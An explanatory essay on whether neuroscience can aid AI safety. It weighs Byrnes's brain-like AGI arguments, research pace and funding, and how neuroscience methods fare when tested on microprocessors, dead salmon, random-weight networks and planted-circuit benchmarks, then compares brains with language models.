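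Defenders also have an answer to the saying that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* points out that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that nobody asks a plane to fly as a bird does, whereas many AI researchers want to match human intelligence. This reply works best for abilities that animals have and machines lack, such as moving around a cluttered room, and less well for writing software, where AI has advanced without anyone knowing how a programmer's brain does it.

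Gershman's more general argument matters more for safety than the history does. He doubts that anyone can find a principle in brain data without already having a theory to look for. Neuroscientists borrowed information theory from engineering to explain how cells encode signals, and statistical mechanics from physics to model memory. They didn't discover either kind of mathematics by watching neurons. If the same holds for alignment, nobody will be able to use a complete map of the hypothalamus to design a reward function until someone has a theory of what good reward functions look like. Byrnes, who wants the map, agrees that this theory is missing.

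Gershman recommends looking for convergence instead of inspiration. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, that is modest evidence that the algorithm is good. Neuroscience would then have a smaller role, as a check on ideas from elsewhere. But although neuroscience has a thin record in making AI capable, it may still help make AI safe. An engineer can build a chess program without knowing anything about people, but needs to know something about them to work out what they value.

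### The race against AI

Mineault and colleagues accept the complaint that neuroscience has historically been far too slow to influence AI in time, and they supply the numbers that critics need. The number of neurons that researchers can record electrically doubles about every 5.2 years. For imaging, in which microscopes track cells that light up when they are active, the doubling time is 1.6 years. The computing used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Something that doubles every $d$ years grows over $t$ years by a factor of

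$$2^{t/d}$$

| What grows | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical recording | 5.2 years | about 2 times |
| Imaging | 1.6 years | about 9 times |
| AI computing, slower estimate | 10 months | 64 times |
| AI computing, faster estimate | 6 months | about 1,000 times |

AI computing therefore outgrows recording by a factor of at least 7 and perhaps more than 500. The faster estimate looks more accurate for leading models. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these trends, estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows four to five times a year, or between 1,000 and 3,000 times over five years.

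These are growth rates for inputs, and neither a thousand times more computing nor nine times more recorded neurons brings a proportional gain in model capability or in understanding of the brain. Researchers have for decades had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, and still can't use it to simulate the worm properly.

How much the gap matters depends on when advanced AI arrives. Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away. If the trends hold, electrical recording will have doubled once in five years, but in 25 years it will have grown 28-fold and imaging about 50,000-fold, which could transform the field. Even if Congress funded the five-year brain-mapping project that Marblestone and Payne propose tomorrow, it would finish at the start of Byrnes's range, and AI laboratories would still have to work out how to use the maps.

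People who know the technology disagree about how fast brains can be mapped. In a 2023 post, *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes wrote that it wasn't crazy to hope for the wiring of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led the mapping of the adult fruit fly's brain commented that colleagues thought a whole mouse brain possible in roughly a decade, and that even this was somewhat optimistic. The engineer said the main bottleneck was still the human checking of the tracing. Byrnes replied that he had only called his dates possible, and that newer labelling methods might remove the bottleneck.

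A trend line can miss a jump of that kind. Marblestone and Payne forecast a roughly 33-fold drop in the price of a mouse connectome, and an improvement that large would take about eight years at imaging's doubling rate.

AI could also speed up neuroscience, most obviously by doing the checking that people do now. But this probably won't help the field catch up, since AI also speeds up AI research. Neuroscientists would still have to wait for mice to grow up, while an AI that writes better training code can start the next experiment immediately.

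The other reply is that the work is useful even if it comes too late for AI, because better recordings and models of the brain could help to treat disease. Mineault and colleagues call this a "default good" outcome. Marblestone and Payne mention autism, schizophrenia and depression, which may involve subtle differences in wiring that current methods miss, and they note that drugs for obesity already act on the hypothalamus. This is a good reason for a health agency to fund the work, but a donor whose only aim is to reduce the risk from AI should give it much less weight.

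### Research that could make AI more dangerous

An impressive discovery in neuroscience might be harmful if it helped people build a brain-like AGI before anyone knew how to control one. For this reason, in *Conclusion*, the last post of his series, Byrnes gives minus five stars on his five-star scale to working out the details of how the learning subsystem learns. He also takes a star off a project that would check whether his own neuroscience is right, because parts of it come uncomfortably close to the same subject.

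Byrnes worries that researchers will understand the cortex before they understand the social instincts. Companies would then have the learning algorithm for a brain-like AGI but no idea how to make it care about anyone. Understanding the social instincts first would give researchers some idea of what to build into such an AGI when one becomes possible. Byrnes thinks the field is on course to understand the cortex first. In the 2023 post he wrote that nearly all of the best researchers with a talent for algorithms work on the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. He also thinks the cortex is the easier problem, because it is fairly uniform, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of special-purpose circuits.

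On his view, general support for "neuroscience for AI safety" is therefore risky, because a programme that funded neuroscientists regardless of what they study would mostly fund the half he would like to slow down.

Much of the enthusiasm for applying neuroscience to AI is about making AI more capable. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025, identifies three gaps for neuroscience to fill: AI systems can't interact well with the physical world, they learn in ways that make them brittle, and they need too much energy and data. Brittleness is partly a safety problem. The other two limit what AI can do and how efficiently it can do it, so removing them would make AI more powerful. Zador also co-wrote the safety roadmap, so he is working on both capabilities and safety.

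The problem is most acute with whole brain simulation. Byrnes would prefer that the first AGI be a simulated person, because people would roughly know what they were getting. But he expects that anyone who could simulate a brain would already know enough to build a brain-like AGI without copying a particular person, and that somebody would do this first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against such research overall but allows that mapping the brain's wiring may be an exception.

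Byrnes makes the same exception. He says a wiring map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, and only indirectly how it learned, which is a bit like having a language model's weights without knowing about gradient descent. He thinks a map of the innate steering circuits would be far more useful. Neuroscientists have already written a great deal about the cortex's structure, he adds, so another map would change little. If he is right, the project that Marblestone and Payne propose would help safety more than capability, even though it would cover entire brains and publish everything.

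Mineault and colleagues respond to the danger by favoring projects that improve safety without drastically increasing capability. They admit that most research of this kind has aimed to make AI more capable. Their stated preference doesn't commit them to anything, and the word "drastically" leaves room for substantial gains in capability. Several of their proposals aim at AI that learns from a few examples or copes with unfamiliar situations, and a company would happily pay for either. Work on the circuits behind compassion fits their preference more easily, because an AI can be very capable without any compassion.

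The first and third premises are also in tension. If brain science has contributed little to AI since its early days, it is unlikely to produce a dangerous breakthrough now. A sceptic can hold both only by arguing that the future will differ from the past, for example because discovering the cortex's learning algorithm would be an unusually large advance that nobody has yet made. Byrnes believes this. Someone who thinks that language models will lead to AGI on their own has much less reason to fear neuroscience, but also less reason to fund it.

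### What else the money could buy

Byrnes cites a tally, using data through 2024, that put worldwide spending on AGI safety at about $150 million a year, including the AI companies' safety teams. He warns that any such total depends on what one counts. Marblestone and Payne's project alone would cost $30 million a year, a fifth of that total.

A sceptic would say the main advantage of the alternatives is that they give quick answers. Researchers who work on current models can find out within a week that an idea is wrong. AE Studio's fine-tuning, for example, took about an hour, and its researchers could then measure the effect on deception. The brain-mapping plan would need years to label one mouse's reward circuits, and other scientists would then have to turn the results into a reward function, train a system with it and see whether the system behaves better. A mistake at any stage might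 take years to show up.

They also work on systems that people already use. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting that May, reports that safety incidents now affect millions of users. It calls for enough investment for safety research to keep pace with AI's capabilities. If money is already short for that, a donor needs a strong reason to fund research on voles instead.

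But Marblestone and Payne ask Congress to add the $30 million a year to the National Science Foundation's appropriation, so it wouldn't come out of the safety budget. Most of it would otherwise go to something unrelated to AI safety, or not be spent. They argue that companies won't pay, because a public map benefits everyone and no firm could capture most of the value. Much more safety work is lost when a safety foundation pays, or when someone who could do alignment research spends five years on microscopes instead.

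Public funding can also pull a project away from safety work. Byrnes found early on that projects designed both to satisfy a conventional funder and to help with AGI safety were a bad compromise, much worse than he had been warned. He thinks he did more good by blogging in the little spare time he had alongside a full-time job and two young children. A mapping project that has to please health agencies, chip designers and alignment researchers could easily end up serving mainly the first two.

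The sceptic's claim that neuroscience draws resources away from better work is also hard to reconcile with how little is spent on it. Nearly all of the $150 million goes to language models and governance. Byrnes estimates that well under 1% goes to technical alignment research that isn't about language models. That is less than $1.5 million a year, and his kind of neuroscience gets only part of it. Moving all of it to language models would add very little to the funding there. Leaving it where it is provides some protection in case advanced AI works differently, since a method that works well on today's models may fail on their successors.

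The fourth premise also doesn't count against everything called neuroscience. Researchers can use current models to try self-other overlap, brain-inspired interpretability and the tests that Dehaene and Naccache suggested. This takes days or weeks, and they can drop whatever fails. The premise is strongest against projects that need years of new brain data before anyone can test the benefit.

Byrnes has recently moved towards the sceptics, at least in how he spends his time. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he writes that after years of progress on how human social drives might work, he sensed "diminishing returns on puzzling over neuroscience". He turned to applying what he knew to alignment, which he compares to wading through deep mud. He says neuroscience had been much easier and more immediately satisfying. He still gives research on social instincts five stars, but his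 account suggests a risk that people trained in brain science will keep working on the brain because progress comes easily there.

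## Whether the methods work on systems already understood

The case for borrowing neuroscience's methods assumes that they work. That is hard to check on a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can instead test the methods on a machine that people designed, or on a network in which they have planted the answer.

The idea goes back to a 2002 essay in which the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists collecting many identical radios, shooting metal particles at them, and recording which damaged part went with which fault. They would end up with a list of important parts but no account of how a radio turns a signal into sound.

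### A computer chip as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches). This gave them the equivalent of a perfect connectome. Because every transistor follows a known rule, the team could write a simulator accurate enough to run the original games.

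Jonas and Kording treated three games as the chip's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play, so they mostly observed the games starting up.

Engineers know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. Adder circuits do the adding, and they are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The question was whether neuroscience's standard analyses would lead anyone towards this description.

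To imitate lesion studies, the researchers jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Jamming any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and jamming any of 1,565 stopped none. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the chip's total.) No transistor on the chip is specialised for a single game such as Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist who got a similar result from an animal might conclude that some cells were specialised for one behaviour. A transistor might belong to a circuit that only one of the three games uses while starting up, and testing a fourth game could change which transistors seem specific to one game.

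Jonas and Kording next looked at tuning, as Hubel and Wiesel did with cells in the cat's visual cortex. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's firing rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to certain brightnesses. They knew that the five transistors they displayed had no direct role in setting the brightness. They suspect the correlation arises because both screen brightness and the processor's activity vary between stages of a game.

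The other analyses also gave results that looked like findings about brains:

- An algorithm designed to find cell types in connectomes sorted the transistors in one region into several types. Some of the groups matched real roles, such as storing a value, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet a group of 64 was clearly coordinated. Neuroscientists have reported the same pattern in neurons and drawn conclusions about how the cells interact.
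- Activity averaged over small regions, which is roughly what some brain recordings measure, showed rhythms that differed from place to place. In a brain, these might pass for a way of sending messages between areas. On the chip they are a by-product.

Granger causality tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another. It correctly identified some connections, such as the registers' influence on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it falsely indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. A false link can appear when two parts respond to the same third part at slightly different times.

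Finally, they described the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six patterns and compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These results are correct, but they don't explain how the chip computes anything.

### Why the results misled

Jonas and Kording could record every transistor without noise, so the problem wasn't a lack of data. One cause was the choice of behaviours. Starting a game uses a large part of the chip, so breaking almost any component it needs has the same effect. If the processor had been repeating the same addition, lesions would have identified the adder. Jonas and Kording also think better theories would have helped, because researchers who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

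"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" accepts that a brain isn't a processor. A neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, brain areas are more specialised, and most animals can lose a single cell without any visible effect. The paper also describes its use of the methods as naive, and a good laboratory would have varied the tasks. The study still shows that lesions and tuning curves can produce results that look publishable whether or not they explain anything, so looking publishable is poor evidence that a result is right. Given its limits, it doesn't show that the methods are worthless.

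### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that a standard analysis found places in the fish's brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations.

The mistake was to run a great many tests without allowing for their number. A scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If each test has a probability $\alpha$ of giving a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $m$ tests is

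$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

With the usual threshold of 0.05, a single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but 20 tests give at least one 64% of the time. In a scan with 10,000 voxels, researchers should expect about ten false alarms from pure noise even with a much stricter threshold of 0.001. Neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, so some of these false alarms will form a cluster that looks like a brain region. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the new threshold is 0.05 ÷ 10,000, or 0.000005, which brings the chance of any false alarm in the whole scan back to about 5%.

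The salmon study helped start a wider review of brain imaging. A 2016 study found that widely used statistical procedures produced too many false positives. A 2020 study reported that research groups working on the same question with the same data had reached different results.

### Random networks that seem to understand

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem. It uses a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, in place of the fish. If a method also finds an explanation in that network, finding one in a trained model is little evidence that the explanation is correct.

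The simplest demonstration uses BERT, an early language model from Google, with its weights randomised. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested many components of its activity for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several passed the usual significance threshold. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove these, as it did for the salmon. But a linear probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted the sentiment better than guessing, and no correction removes that result, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a sentence containing "terrible" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference.

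The right comparison is therefore with random networks instead of with guessing. The researchers trained the same probe on $B$ randomised copies of a model and calculated

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 100 random copies matches the trained model, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, it is 8/101, or about 0.08, which isn't significant by the usual standard. They applied this test to three claims about what trained models represent.

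| Claim | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random copies |
|---|---|---|
| BERT represents the sentiment of a review | Every layer does much better | No layer is significantly better, though later layers show a rising trend |
| BERT represents parts of speech | High accuracy, highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Pythia, a small open model, represents where places are on a map | Even the raw word representations do much better | The last layers are clearly better |

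A weaker version of the third claim held up. For the map test, the researchers randomised everything except the model's initial representations of words. Those representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The share fell to about 38% after the random layers, whereas it rose slightly in the trained model. The trained layers therefore do add information about location, but most of what the probe detects is already present before the first layer.

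### Sparse autoencoders on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders, training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. To score a feature, a language model describes it from passages in which it is active. A model then tries to tell, from that description, which passages have the correct words highlighted.

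For the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored about the same. In a control that gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared, scores were near chance. This suggests that the random version scored well because of features that respond to a single word. A feature that responds only to "serendipitous", for example, is easy to find and describe even though the random network has learned nothing about the word.

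The scores do sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones. The gap was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of chess-playing models had found clear differences. Heap and colleagues also found that the two differ in the range of words their features respond to. Features in later layers of trained models respond to a wider range, as one would expect if they represent more abstract ideas, while those in random models mostly still respond to only one word or a few.

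### Planting the answer

Researchers can use a random network to check a method for false positives, but to test whether it finds real features, they need data built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial 100-dimensional activations by adding features from a set of 3,200, with about 20 active at a time. They then gave four leading types of sparse autoencoder the correct total number of features and the correct number active at a time.

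When every feature was equally common, three of the four types rebuilt the activations fairly well, accounting for about 67% of the variation, but recovered almost none of the features. One of them found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which strictly limits how many features it can use for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in practice, TopK recovered 43% and the rest recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common features. This is worrying for safety work, because signs of a rare and dangerous behaviour would probably be among the uncommon features.

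They also tested autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 2B model, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the first, the feature directions were random and fixed. In the second, the patterns that trigger each feature were random and fixed. In the third, the directions could move only a limited distance from a random starting point.

| Measure (out of 1) | Handicapped | Fully trained |
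|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of describing the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature and turns that far towards it reaches a similarity of 0.6 with that feature, so it could pick up a good deal of real structure. Even so, the results show that a high score on these measures doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

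Researchers can also build a whole algorithm into a network. *Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that translates a short, readable program directly into the weights of a transformer. People fully understand how the resulting network works, but it is strange because most of its weights are zero and it has no superposition.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) made more realistic test cases by training networks to carry out a known program in a known place. The training swaps activations between inputs. Suppose a program calculates (a + b) × c, and one part of the network is supposed to hold a + b. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the answer is (1 + 2) × 3 = 9. If the researchers replace that part's activations with the ones it has for the inputs 4, 5 and 6, it should now hold 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should answer 9 × 3 = 27. Training rewards the network for behaving this way, and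 penalises it if swapping activations in any other part changes the answer.

Gupta and colleagues built 86 of these networks and used 16 of them to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat a method that tries to learn which components matter. A fast approximation based on gradients did poorly, but an improved version was competitive with ACDC. These networks are tiny and perform one task each, so the ranking may not hold for large language models. But because the correct circuits were known, researchers could establish that some methods worked better than others, which they couldn't have done from how convincing the explanations seemed.

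### When several explanations pass

Even a method that never reports a nonexistent mechanism can give too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained many different circuits that could each compute XOR on their own. A single circuit had several valid interpretations, and two different algorithms passed a perfect version of the swapping test.

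*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a simpler network that shows how this happens. Neurons A and B each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If researchers silence one neuron, the network still works, so the other looks like the whole circuit. In a lesion study, which looks for parts the network can't do without, neither neuron would seem to matter.

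A better experiment sets the input to 0 and forces A to be 1. The output changes to 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters, because it predicts 0. Forcing B to be 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters, leaving the correct one, which includes both. The right experiment is easy to find in a network this small. Large language models also have backup pathways that take over when researchers remove a part, but nobody knows in advance where they are or when they become active.

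### What full access adds

Defenders of interpretability can reply that researchers have far better access to an AI model than to a brain. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, written by a Cosyne attendee, extends the joke about radios and microprocessors by asking whether a neuroscientist could understand a chatbot, and answers "Maybe?"

But Jonas and Kording had the same advantage with their chip. They knew every connection, could repeat every run exactly and could break any part. That access didn't give them an understanding of the chip, so it doesn't guarantee an understanding of a language model either.

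Access does allow much better controls. Anyone with an open model can easily make a hundred copies with the same architecture and random weights, whereas nobody can copy a brain's anatomy and randomize its synapses. Even 20 random copies are enough to reach a $p$ of 1/21, just under 0.05. Researchers can also plant a known answer in a model, or intervene precisely enough to distinguish two rival explanations. The workspace study of Claude included a related control, comparing swaps inside and outside the J-space.

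Several researchers want to make such checks routine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state what kind of explanation they are looking for, report how uncertain it is, compare it with suitable random networks, and publish all the explanations if several fit the evidence equally well. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with ideas.

Others have taken their rules from neuroscience. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas and colleagues point out that critics of interpretability raise problems that cognitive neuroscientists have long faced. They propose a common framework for developing and refining explanations, which requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests.

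*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* sorts methods by Marr's levels and asks researchers to state their assumptions at each level. The chip example shows why this is useful. Calling something a Donkey Kong transistor links a physical part directly to a behaviour and leaves out the algorithm that connects them. In 2022, one of the paper's co-authors, Grace Lindsay, proposed testing neuroscience's tools on artificial networks. The same kind of test could show whether these frameworks are worth the extra work, by checking whether researchers who follow them find planted algorithms more often than researchers who don't.

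### What this means for hiring neuroscientists

These results are a reason not to hire someone just because they know neuroscience's techniques. Someone who runs a standard analysis on a language model without suitable controls will get false positives, as the dead salmon study did, and will get them faster because there is so much data.

They are also a reason to hire neuroscientists who have learned from the field's failures, because interpretability researchers are making similar ones:

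| Error in neuroscience | Counterpart in interpretability |
|---|---|
| Testing thousands of voxels without a correction | Testing every component of every layer for a correlation |
| Inferring an emotion from activity in a region that serves many purposes | Assuming that a model uses whatever information a probe can find in it |
| Different groups reaching different results from the same data | Circuits that change with small choices in the method |

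Someone who has watched colleagues withdraw a result for one of these reasons may be quicker to doubt their own results. Kording is a neuroscientist, and the salmon study came from brain imaging researchers, so some people in the field are willing to expose flaws in its methods.

But neuroscientists aren't the only ones with this experience. Psychologists went through their own replication crisis, and statisticians developed the corrections. Machine-learning researchers were testing their tools on randomised networks by 2018. That year, Adebayo and colleagues scrambled an image classifier's weights and found that some popular maps of which pixels matter to its output still looked plausible. Researchers can also bring a field's bad habits along with its lessons. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* warns that psychology has weak theories, neglects formal skills and relies too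 much on testing for effects. It also warns that AI researchers tend to mistake their models for theories of the mind, so collaborators could end up with the faults of both fields.

So the evidence supports preferring one kind of neuroscientist over another more strongly than it supports preferring neuroscientists over everyone else. An employer could distinguish the two kinds by asking applicants what their favourite method would find in a network with random weights, and how they would check.

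## How far brains and AI models are alike

Anyone who uses a fact about brains to predict what an AI model will do is arguing by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument of this kind as one that starts from similarities people already accept and concludes that there is a further one. In outline:

1. Brains have properties A, B and C, and they also have property D.
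2. AI models have properties A, B and C.
3. So AI models probably have property D too.

The conclusion never follows with certainty, and adding more similarities doesn't help much. The argument is strong if A, B and C cause D, and weak if they merely occur alongside it. The philosopher Mary Hesse made a similar point in 1966. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, she held that in a fruitful scientific analogy, causal relations connect the properties within each system.

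One of Hesse's examples compares sound with light. Both reflect off surfaces and spread out after passing through a gap, because both are waves. A physicist who knows that sound waves can cancel each other out can therefore predict that light waves can too. But nineteenth-century physicists also inferred that light must travel through some substance, as sound travels through air, and they were wrong, because not all waves need one.

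### The main differences

Brains and language models both consist of many simple units whose connections change with experience. They differ in most other ways that might matter.

| | Human brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Synapses change with the activity of the cells they join, under the influence of chemicals such as dopamine | Gradient descent adjusts all the weights to reduce one overall error |
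| Training data | Years of sights, sounds and touch, with perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13 | Trillions of tokens of text, often with images, followed by training with rewards |
| Body and senses | Controls a body that can go hungry, feel pain and die | Usually has no body, and receives text, images or sound |
| Memory after training | Synapses keep changing throughout life | Weights normally stay fixed, so the model relies on the text in front of it and any notes its software saves |
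| Energy | About 20 watts | Hundreds of watts for a single high-end chip, and large models need several |

Language models learn from far more words than people do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 100,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard.

Whether a difference between brains and AI models matters depends on the claim being made. A model's lack of a body matters little to a claim about how it recognises dogs, but a lot to a claim about fear. Energy matters to claims about how activity is organised, because a brain has to limit its activity to save energy, while a language model does not have to limit its activity unless its designers add a penalty for it.

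### Edge detectors

The best-established similarity is in early vision. Image classifiers trained on photographs learn edge detectors in their first layers much like those in V1, though nobody programs them to.

Olshausen and Field's sparse-coding program also learned edge detectors, although it didn't classify images or use the brain's learning rule. Because the three learners are so different, their edge detectors probably come from what they share, pictures of a world full of edges. A new system that learns from such pictures will probably detect edges too. The similarity is much weaker evidence about later stages of processing, where an ordinary classifier can still mistake a slightly altered picture of a chihuahua for a microwave.

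### Predicting brain activity from language models

Researchers usually measure how closely a language model resembles the brain by testing how well the model's activations predict brain activity. Volunteers listen to stories in a scanner, and the model processes the same words. The researchers fit a weighted sum of the model's activations to the signal in each voxel, then test it on a story they left out of the fitting. The score is the correlation, $r$, between the predicted and measured signals. Its square, $r^2$, is roughly the share of the signal's variation that the model accounts for.

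Language models do better on this measure than simpler alternatives. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares several on one set of story recordings:

| What the prediction uses | $r$ | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the words arrive | 0.123 | 1.5% |
| Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers | 0.158 | 2.5% |
| BERT, which takes context into account | 0.219 | 4.8% |
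| Features from large language models | about 0.36 | 13% |

The best predictions still leave most of the signal unexplained, though some of the remainder is noise that no model could predict. Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable because researchers choose different voxels and procedures.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tests whether single artificial neurons match single voxels in brain scans. In 12 models, the best-matching neuron for each voxel had an average correlation of only about 0.07. Rotating the activations, which mixes the neurons without losing information, lowered the average match by about 17% in one experiment and 27% in another, and the match fell in all 12 models. So individual neurons match voxels slightly better than arbitrary mixtures of neurons do. This doesn't show which features the neurons and voxels both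 track, since mixing would also weaken the match of a neuron that only tracked sentence length.

Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, compared the activations of a 2023 model, LLaMA2-7B, with a description that anyone can read. It scores each word on 65 properties, such as whether it has to do with faces, movement, taste or harm. They predicted the brain activity of seven listeners from the model, from the 65 scores, and from both together. The overlap between the first two is

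$$C = r^2_{\text{model}} + r^2_{\text{scores}} - r^2_{\text{both}}$$

Using the rounded figures, the overlap is 0.039 + 0.028 − 0.039 = 0.028. The 65 properties therefore overlap with about 71% of what the model explained, even though the model could use hundreds of preceding words and the scores could use only ten. Four language models produced the scores, and two were from the same family as LLaMA2-7B, which could have inflated the overlap. But the scores agreed fairly well with the judgements of 921 people.

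This suggests that most of the similarity comes from ordinary word meanings. A person following a story has to track who is doing what, and so does a program that predicts the next word. Their internal states will be correlated even if they do this in entirely different ways.

Several findings fit that explanation. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found the likeness between models and brains in Mandarin, English and French. But some layers matched the brain better than others, and this could not be explained by how unexpected each word was or by how much each layer compressed its information. The researchers doubt that a model's layers correspond to successive stages in the cortex. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) found that the match during conversation was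 best in the middle layers of three models. If the layers copied the brain's stages, different brain areas would match best at different depths.

### Simpler causes

Some of the reported likeness may have nothing to do with language. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi and Hadidi (2024) examined the common practice of shuffling sentences before dividing them into training and test sets. This splits neighbouring sentences between the two sets, and their brain readings are alike because brain signals change slowly. With the data divided this way, a trivial feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted brain signals better than language models did, and accounted for most of what the models explained.

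Feghhi and Hadidi also explained why untrained models had scored surprisingly well. These models' scores reflected only the length of a sentence and its position in the passage. With proper test sets, these two features and fixed word representations accounted for most of the trained models' scores, while context added a little. Hadidi, Feghhi and Song reached similar conclusions in a larger study in *Nature Communications*, though they noted that many studies avoid these mistakes. According to *Open reviews* (2025), shuffling undermines two core results of a 2021 paper that helped popularise such comparisons.

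The strictest test so far is Jia's (2026) *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, which reanalyzes brain recordings made mainly with electrodes and magnetic sensors. To count as real, a match between model and brain had to beat every control, show the same pattern across recording sites as a match between brains, depend on a specific mechanism in the model, and come close to the agreement between brain recordings. None of the 146 comparisons passed. One control used the model's own activations, shifted in time so they no longer lined up with the words being spoken, and it often did as well as the real model.

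That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a test that can miss the likeness between two human brains can also miss one between a brain and a model. Jia ran a version of the same test on brain recordings, checking whether the pattern in one recording matched the pattern in another. The recordings passed on one dataset, where the researchers compared repeated runs, but failed on a second, where they compared different people.

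Other results suggest that the likeness isn't all an artefact. In the story recordings above, the speed of the words explained 1.5% of the variation and large language models explained about 13%, so speed can't account for most of what the models explained. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlations persisted with fewer dimensions and a different similarity measure, and that they depended on training with human language.

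*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. These models did worse on language tests, particularly of meaning and grammar, and the paper concluded that likeness to the brain is necessary for language ability. A simpler explanation is that the training removed information about meaning, which any system needs for those tests, whether or not it works like a brain.

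Language models and brains represent some of the same information about words, so neuroscientists can use one to help predict the other. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* goes further and recommends treating the models as laboratory organisms that researchers can perturb and evolve, though it accepts that nobody built them to explain the brain. But the recordings don't show that brains and models use the same algorithms, and contain almost no evidence about whether a model's goals resemble a person's.

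### Concept cells and multimodal neurons

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described recordings from people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had put electrodes deep in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. One cell fired in response to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. Neuroscientists call such cells concept cells. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues found "multimodal neurons" with the same property in CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. One responded to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and to pictures of the word "spider".

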